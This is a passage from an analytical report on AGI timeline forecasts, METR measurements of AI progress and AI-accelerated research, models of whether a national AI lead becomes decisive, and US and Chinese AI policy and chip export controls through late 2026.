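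AI researchers gave much later dates in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the replies of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences.

| Who answered, and when | What would count | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam | 2028 |
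| IST respondents, April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can take over every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the forecast date was 69 years later when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks", even though both versions asked when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. Perhaps respondents asked about occupations pictured particular jobs, such as nursing or politics, and thought of reasons why a machine could not do them.

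Some of the remaining spread in the forecasts arises because some definitions are more demanding than others. A system could pass an exam years before it could assemble a model car, and assemble the car long before it could do every task more cheaply than a human worker. A late date that depends on robotics should give little reassurance to a government that mainly fears cyberattacks, since an AI could be very good at hacking without a robot body.

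Forecasts also depend on assumptions that readers easily overlook. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This is sensible for a survey about technology, but it excludes a war over Taiwan or a campaign of sabotage. A defence ministry that uses the forecast to decide whether to sabotage a rival is therefore relying on a date estimated on the assumption of no sabotage.

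Forecasts also depend on when a survey is taken. The researchers' median date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, and a repeat of the survey would probably give earlier dates again. Several IST respondents said they had shortened their own forecasts in recent months. Experts may be learning from progress or overreacting to the latest models, and it will be hard to tell which until the predicted dates arrive.

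People who know a lot about policy can also struggle with probabilities. IST asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence. Seventeen people gave the years in an order that made no sense, and two more gave them in exactly reverse order. A confusing form may be partly to blame, but governments ask for estimates in much the same way.

### Planning without a date

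A government could reasonably conclude that AGI within ten years is likely enough to plan for, but that its timing is too uncertain to plan around a particular date. The IST respondents' median implies at least an even chance by 2036. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task. A straight line between those points gives about 28 per cent by 2036, so even an official who trusted only this slower forecast would have no grounds for ignoring the possibility.

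The disagreement about dates may also matter less to the decision to race than it appears. In the earlier worked example, both forecasts exceed the 25 per cent threshold for accelerating first if the first-mover advantage is the larger one, but no forecast would be high enough if it is the smaller one. Those numbers were invented, but they suggest that a government that considers only whether the date is 2032 or 2047 neglects the more important question of how much being first would be worth.

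Forecast dates matter more for investments that take years to produce results. A programme to bury data centres might finish too late if AGI arrives in 2030, while emergency spending that starts now would be hard to sustain until 2050. Officials could get more useful answers by asking forecasters about particular capabilities, such as when an AI could find and exploit flaws in a power grid without human help. That question has a clearer answer than one about AGI, and people can bet on it even if they disagree about what AGI means.

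## Measurements of AI progress and of how long a lead lasts

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but researchers can test what current systems do. These tests show very fast progress on tasks that a computer can grade and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. Companies have led one another by weeks or months. Nobody has measured the quantities that would determine whether such a lead could grow into dominance, so governments are still guessing how valuable it is to be first.

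### How near AGI is

METR, a non-profit in California, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times those who succeed, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed on half its attempts. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

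*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach a full working month by about May 2027, and at the seven-month rate it would take a year longer.

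A time horizon of one working month on METR's scale implies less capability than it seems to. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that the people it timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and that every task had a clear goal that software could check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't check, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

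METR's time horizon trend has survived some checking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in those estimates could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On that reading, the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

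Progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer, more open-ended tasks and found that exponential gains continued on some capabilities. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is fairly representative of an AI researcher's work, so this is a real gap.

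An earlier METR experiment compared the research ability of AI and people in terms of money. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that a further 1 per cent gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000, tried to improve on a record that people had already optimised heavily. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. METR calculated that, at best, AI was better value than human work only for budgets below $3,300, though newer models might do better.

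In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI. He finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so this gap alone does not contradict its view. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted, which is stronger evidence against them. But METR's trend implies only one doubling in four months, so this is a short period on which to reject a seven-year trend.

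### AI that speeds up AI research

Some evidence for a short timeline comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

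METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's researchers using AI, mostly as an assistant. If so, Anthropic would have improved its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. Their company was improving its models only twice as fast, so officials who rely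 on what AI researchers tell them could badly overestimate the effect.

METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means that foreign governments must either trust METR or spy on Anthropic.

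### Why outsiders can misjudge

Some models are now too capable for the tests to measure well. METR can find a model's limit only with tasks the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 hours to 66. At a doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A government that saw the curve flatten after that could mistake the limits of the test for the limits of AI.

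A score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1 per cent. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to it. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models from different companies, but a defence ministry assessing what a rival could do should look at the higher one, because the rival would use the best software it had.

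Both figures show how quickly a hard test can become easy. The same happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to about 98 per cent in September 2026, although Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected many of the problems in between. Neither test comes close to covering all the work people do.

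Companies also keep their best models to themselves. METR's report covered three internal Anthropic models, and Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had finished training the first in July. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer who knew only the public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

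Specialists also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If full-time researchers underestimated a company a few miles away, officials in Beijing could easily underestimate it too, or overcorrect after reading the headlines.

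### How long a lead lasts

American companies often overtake one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held the record on METR's chart for only 16 days before losing it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models were released two months apart, but METR had taken much of that time to test GPT-5.2. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed both.

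The gap between countries has lasted longer. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026), Epoch AI found gaps of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leaders by about three months on average. That average is probably lower partly because American companies, chiefly Meta, made some of the best open models in the earlier years, although most of the strongest are now Chinese.

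By late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored about 46, according to Xiaomi. This 12-point gap can't be converted directly into months, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a larger gap in one field. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more. The US government has an interest in that result. Those skills matter most for a cyberattack.

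These estimates are too rough to show who is ahead when the gap is small. The uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 alone was equivalent to twice the average Chinese lag. The estimates also use release dates. If American companies hold back their best models for several months and Chinese companies do not, the real gap is that much longer than the published one, and it is shorter if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer.

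The United States has a clearer advantage in computing power. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI and its collaborators found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China had 15 per cent. On these figures, China could run only about a fifth as many copies of a given model as the United States could. However, the survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and states have good reason to hide clusters, so China's true share could be quite different.

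### How followers catch up

A follower can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published an account of how it was trained. OpenAI had already shown competitors that the approach was feasible, whereas Frisch and Peierls had to work out by calculation that an atomic bomb was.

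Distillation is more direct. A developer sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies also routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1, to improve much smaller models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation supports Anthropic's long-standing argument for stricter limits on chip sales to China, so its claims about how much its rivals gained deserve some caution.

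Distillation transfers only what the teacher model's outputs reveal, and the follower still has to build a capable model to train. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that its owner never releases, so keeping models internal lengthens a lead as well as hiding it.

Theft could close the gap faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could run it at once, but would need the methods behind it to build its successor. Such methods also leak. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with technology companies in China.

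### What seven months is worth

A lag of a few months would be minor for most products, but it matters more if AI speeds up AI research, even if the lag never grows longer.

Suppose a follower always repeats the leader's progress exactly six months later. While both advance at the normal rate, the leader's models are ahead by half a year of normal progress. Then AI doubles the leader's pace of research. Six months later, when the follower reaches the same point and also doubles its pace, the leader is ahead by a full year of normal progress. If both advanced at six times the normal pace, the leader would be ahead by three years of normal progress, although the follower would still need only six months to match the leader's current models.

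The measured lead would stay at six months throughout, even as the gap in ability widened. An official in Washington could cite the six months to argue that the lead was too short to matter, while an official in Beijing could panic at the widening gap. Whether the lead mattered would depend on what the side ahead could do in those six months.

### Decisive economic advantage

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a temporary AI lead keeps growing instead of fading. He models a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. The leader's initial advantage lasts 3 to 24 months. After that, only the feedback between these gaps determines whether the lead grows or fades.

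Some forces close a gap, such as imitation and investment by the follower. Others widen it. Wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI, and better AI is worth using more widely. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and if hardware is plentiful it beats the forces of convergence when

βρ > λₓλ_z.

Here β is how strongly a gap in use adds to the gap in quality, and ρ is how strongly a gap in quality adds to the gap in use. The two λs are the rates at which each gap would change by itself, and both are negative when gaps fade. Suppose each gap would fade by itself at 20 per cent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the product on the left is 0.01 and the product on the right is 0.04, so the lead eventually shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, it eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year. Whether a lead lasts can therefore depend on a fairly small difference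 in β and ρ, which nobody has measured.

When hardware is scarce, revenue drives the feedback loop. The leader earns more, buys more chips and data centres, uses its AI more widely and learns more from that use. A chip shortage can then protect the leader from the follower, because only the leader can afford to expand.

The third route is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up its own improvement so much that the quality gap widens by itself. This is the case in the formula where λₓ is above zero and the lead always grows. Sytsma simulated 4,000 cases with values drawn evenly from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

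That result depends heavily on the ranges chosen. Sytsma let λₓ fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the cases had an intelligence explosion built in. Separating the cases with an explosion from those without one gives a different result.

| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases, approximately | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Cases with a hundredfold income gap within 20 years | 1,942 | 82 |
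| As a share of the group | 78% | 5% |
| Hundredfold gaps that strong countermeasures prevented | 12% | 93% |

The first and third rows are calculated from Sytsma's published ranges and totals. Without an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold gap is possible but rare, and more than half of the cases return to parity. Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of hundredfold gaps only from 46 to 62 per cent when investment adjusted quickly, and it hardly changed the share of leads that faded. In this model, the size of the initial lead matters much less than whether the lead is self-reinforcing.

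METR's findings at Anthropic make an intelligence explosion more plausible, but they do not show that λₓ is positive. λₓ describes the gap between two blocs, so it is positive only if AI speeds up the leader's research by more than imitation helps the follower. Sytsma derived his upper limit by assuming that only the leader has automated its research, that this quadruples the pace of its software progress, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. If the quadrupling is replaced with METR's doubling, his formula gives about 0.18, which would still be an explosion. But the formula gives a positive number for any speed-up, so it cannot show whether the lead would fade.

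The last row of the table covers a follower that restricts the leader's access to chips and hardware supply chains once the leader is five times as rich. Acting earlier works better, especially in an intelligence explosion. A government that took this literally would have a reason to act against a rival before it knew which kind of race it was in, which is close to the logic of preventive attack. It might also be unable to restrict its rival's access. China, for example, could not easily do this to the United States and its allies, because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

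Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and stays under control, and he leaves out alliances. Even in an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold economic gap took about ten years to appear on average. He also distinguishes economic dominance from coercion and does not claim that a country 100 times as rich as its rival could make it obey.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

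James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues explains why it might not. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy or disable almost every weapon at the first attempt. Most estimates gave China about 600 warheads in 2025, and a 99 per cent effective strike against that many would leave six.

AGI might find submarines and mobile launchers better than any human analyst. But the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their controls off any network and develop other means of delivery. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against the real target, and even a perfect missile defence would not get a full test before the war itself. Fearon is less worried about conquest than about AGI helping small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or allowing subversion large enough to undermine whole societies.

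I find this persuasive as advice to a potential attacker,

 who would have to stake its own cities on an untested plan. It is less reassuring to the potential victim. If nobody can test a disarming strike, nobody can prove that it would fail either. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon's argument does most to prevent war if both governments accept it, and the weaker one has more reason to doubt it.

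### Adoption against invention

Even without nuclear weapons, inventing AGI first might not be decisive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to spread its use. Ding's historical work gives the idea some support. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but he attributes the rise of the American economy largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers.

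Jackson adds that the benefits of AI arrive over years and that accidents reduce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to failures and misuse. A rival that starts two years later with the same yearly gains but loses only 20 catches up in total benefits by the end of the eighth year. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, but he cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. On this view, safety work helps a country win, whereas in RAND's game-theory model it mainly slows a country down.

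The history may not apply to AGI. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn new skills and reorganise factories. A system that could do any human job could do much of that work itself, and the country that had it first might also adopt it fastest. Building power stations and factories would still take time, and laws would still slow adoption. Jackson's argument is therefore stronger for the AI of the next few years than for the kind of AGI that enthusiasts expect.

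### The case for a decisive lead

The argument that a lead in AI could be decisive is stronger now than it was in 2024. AI already speeds up research at one leading company. The leader can keep its best models internal, where nobody can distil them, and run more copies because it has more chips. A seven-month lead would then be worth more each year. Sytsma cites Tom Davidson's argument that faster growth alone could give one country effective dominance, and Daniel Kokotajlo's that a decisive advantage could emerge even if progress were gradual. Neither argument requires the leader to launch a disarming strike. The leader could wait until its rival depended on it for trade, medicine and defence, and nuclear weapons would do little to counter that dependence.

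Each step in the argument has some support, but all of them have to hold for years. The leader's security has to keep out spies throughout, while American companies switch to rivals' products and hire rivals' staff every few months. The speed-up has to extend from well-defined tasks to choosing what to research, where METR's November tests found models weakest. The rival also has to accept a slow defeat that it can foresee.

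### What the figures contradict and what they leave open

The measurements show that AI progress has not stalled, at least on tasks with checkable answers. They also show that China is not many years behind, though they give little support to the belief that it has drawn level. DeepSeek followed o1 quickly, which gives a government reason to doubt that releasing the first AGI would by itself secure a long monopoly. But o1 was on public sale, so other leads may not vanish as quickly.

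The figures don't show whether AI will learn the judgement that research requires, or whether a lead would compound if it did. Someone could correctly believe that AGI is near and still be badly wrong about both. Companies could provide better evidence by regularly reporting how much AI, including their internal models, speeds up their research, and inspectors could check the figures without publishing the methods. Until they do, a government will learn that a rival's lead is compounding only some time after it has started.

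## What the United States and China have said and done

The American government says it is racing China in AI, but has never clearly said that the race is to build AGI. Chinese leaders talk mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Both states are plainly competing for chips, markets and military advantage. It is much harder to tell from their documents and conduct whether either expects AGI soon, or expects AGI to determine who dominates the world.

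### What Washington is racing for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most explicit official call for an AGI race. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this recommendation in *Against racing to AGI* as an example of the view they oppose. The commission wanted long contracts for AI and cloud companies and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the commission's long report offered hardly any evidence of this.

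In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", the White House was less specific about what winning meant. It wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, but it set no goal of building AGI. Most of the plan's measures, such as faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and exports of American AI to allies, would help American companies whether or not AGI is near. The plan also included research into how models work and tests for national-security risks.

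Jackson lists five things a country can mean by an AI race: building AGI, spreading AI through the economy, dominating the world market for AI systems, applying AI to military power and intelligence, and avoiding a disastrous race to the bottom on safety. The Action Plan is mostly about economic adoption, market dominance, and military and intelligence uses.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform where AI could help design experiments and test hypotheses. The mission is the closest effort so far to what the commission wanted, but its purpose is to speed up science with AI, and the order itself provided no new money.

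Trump's statements about AI are hard to interpret because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration calls AI of every kind "super intelligence", or SI. On 20 November 2026 he told reporters that the United States was leading, that China was second and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites CBS News. An AI researcher who said this would mean that the first country to build superintelligence takes everything, but Trump may mean only that AI is important. An analyst in Beijing who missed the difference could report that Trump had announced a race for world domination.

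Trump seems to see little danger in the technology. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in a speech in Shenzhen the day before, he called it the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution and almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling. In RAND's game-theory model, a leader who sees such a large prize and so little danger has a strong incentive to accelerate, provided he also thinks the loser would get much less.

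### What the chip rules suggest

Export controls are better evidence of what the US government believes than slogans are, because they cost American companies sales. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month, the government stopped sales of the best AI chips to China.

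Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its second-tier H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The US government would probably not have allowed this if it believed that coming second to China in AI meant subjugation.

The rules tightened again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. That same week Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He therefore either does not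 expect anyone to have won the AI race by 2029 or does not think those chips will affect the result.

The new rule alone does not show that Washington had become more afraid of Chinese AI. It followed allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, which Beijing calls a smear, and an open quarrel in the cabinet. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling chips to China, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more hawkish. Democrats had also just won control of Congress and were promising to press for stricter controls. Trump then said he would not let American companies build any data centres abroad, although his rule had exempted them from the licences. He seems to have two separate aims, keeping investment at home and keeping chips from China.

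### What Beijing wants

China's main AI policy promotes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to expand the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan's target is for intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Setting a penetration target for 2030 suggests that China does not expect one system to change everything within a few years. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had told the Communist Party's Politburo that China's AI should be strongly oriented towards applications.

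China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, continues AI Plus and makes technological self-reliance a priority. In its proposals for the plan, the party leadership had asked for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in fields such as chips and basic software. The request covered machine tools and advanced materials as well as AI, so its urgent wording is not specific to an AI race.

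There is some evidence that China wants AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo said that the country should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render either as "artificial general intelligence" or as the less ambitious "general-purpose AI". The ambitions of Chinese companies are clearer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. He also said in 2024 that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. If these companies succeed, the Chinese government could end up with AGI even if it does not share their aims.

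A third possibility is that China is content to follow closely and win later through lower prices and wider use. Its companies have trailed the American leaders by about seven months on average, and they publish the weights of many of their best models. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Giving models away makes sense for winning customers and setting standards, but not for seeking a monopoly on a decisive weapon. However, lagging companies have a commercial reason to publish weights anyway, and they could stop if they took the lead.

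The best recent evidence against an all-out Chinese race to AGI is how few H200s China has ordered. The H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, but Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that it was probably "many years behind". Chinese regulators had already told large companies in 2025 to stop buying some Nvidia chips. A government that expected AGI in two or three years would want every H200 it could get, while one planning for ten or fifteen years might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on Nvidia later.

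This evidence is incomplete. Beijing might fear that American chips contain ways to track or disable them, and so might refuse to buy them even if it were racing. The rule on foreign data centres exists because Washington thinks Chinese companies have been renting better chips abroad, so those companies may want computing power more than the H200 orders imply.

The evidence therefore best supports the view that Chinese government policy focuses on adopting AI. Some companies aim to build AGI, and the state may see it as a hedge. The documents could be misleading, because a government racing to build AGI would have reason to hide it, but the chips and electricity it needed would be harder to hide.

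### What the money shows

Analysts at Bank of America forecast in mid-2025 that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) in AI that year, with about 400 billion yuan coming from government. In the same year Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, largely data centres. The American total is four to five times the Chinese one, although the two figures do not cover quite the same things. The United States also has about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China.

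If China is racing the United States, it is doing so with a fifth of the chips and a quarter of the money, although its companies can build some things more cheaply. This gap could reflect modest aims, or strong aims held back by export controls. Liang's complaint about chips suggests that export controls are holding DeepSeek back, while the unbought H200s suggest that the state's aims are modest.

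American spending is just as ambiguous. Four companies spent over 1 per cent of the country's annual output, a larger share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. But they hoped to sell cloud computing, advertising and AI subscriptions, and would have had reason to build a great deal even if China had no AI industry. In China the state supplies most of the investment, so spending is a slightly better guide to what the government wants. The amounts look like those of a large industrial programme. For comparison, China's state-backed chip fund of 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, to be spent over many years.

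### Whether the race is self-fulfilling

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a nation's safety depends on who gets it, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. They think the fourth is false for now. They accept that racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct affects whether its rival races. If the United States races because it expects China to, it may lead China to race.

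Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes a similar charge in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepts that the two countries compete in AI, but finds little evidence that China is racing for superintelligence and decisive advantage. He warns that repeating this claim could start such a race. He also points out that the story helps American companies that want to avoid regulation. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that restrictive rules on copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

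The mechanism is sound in theory. In the earlier example with the smaller prize, a government preferred restraint only while it thought the chance of its rival accelerating was below 25 per cent. An American speech that raised the Chinese government's estimate from 15 to 30 per cent would change its choice, even if the speech was meant for American voters.

The record so far only partly supports the claim that American talk of AGI is driving Chinese policy. If it were, one would expect Beijing to have answered the commission's report or the Action Plan with its own AGI programme, and it has not. Beijing published AI Plus a month after the Action Plan, but Chinese leaders had been using that slogan since early 2024. American policy has clearly strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, but through export controls rather than talk of AGI. That drive will leave Beijing better able to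 race later if it decides to.

People who think China is competing seriously reply that its government does not need to have decided anything yet. They argue that DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build AGI or something beyond it, that the state could take over their work quickly, and that foreigners might learn of such a decision too late. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay had a following in Washington, wrote that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. JD Vance, the vice-president, asked in a 2025 interview whether China would pause if America did, or whether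 Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

If the United States stopped AI development for half a year, China would close most of the average seven-month gap if it kept its current pace. It might not keep that pace, because Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by copying their outputs, and would have less to learn from during a pause. Few critics of the race want the United States to stop alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, and regard unilateral restraint as only one of several ways to influence a rival.

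The reply is a strong argument against a long American pause with nothing in return. It is a weaker argument for racing, because it shows that China might catch up, but not that China is racing to do so or that its catching up would be disastrous. The United States could respond to the same evidence by guarding its model weights and keeping its advantage in chips. But *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one country's reasonable precautions can look like aggression to another. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the November chip rule.

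### Whether fear of rivals has weakened safety

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody while others went ahead.

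This is unusually good evidence because Anthropic wrote the belief into the rule. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team can be careful if it knows it is far ahead but not if the race is close, and Anthropic's policy now reflects much the same idea. The condition will also be hard to meet because the leading companies overtake one another so often.

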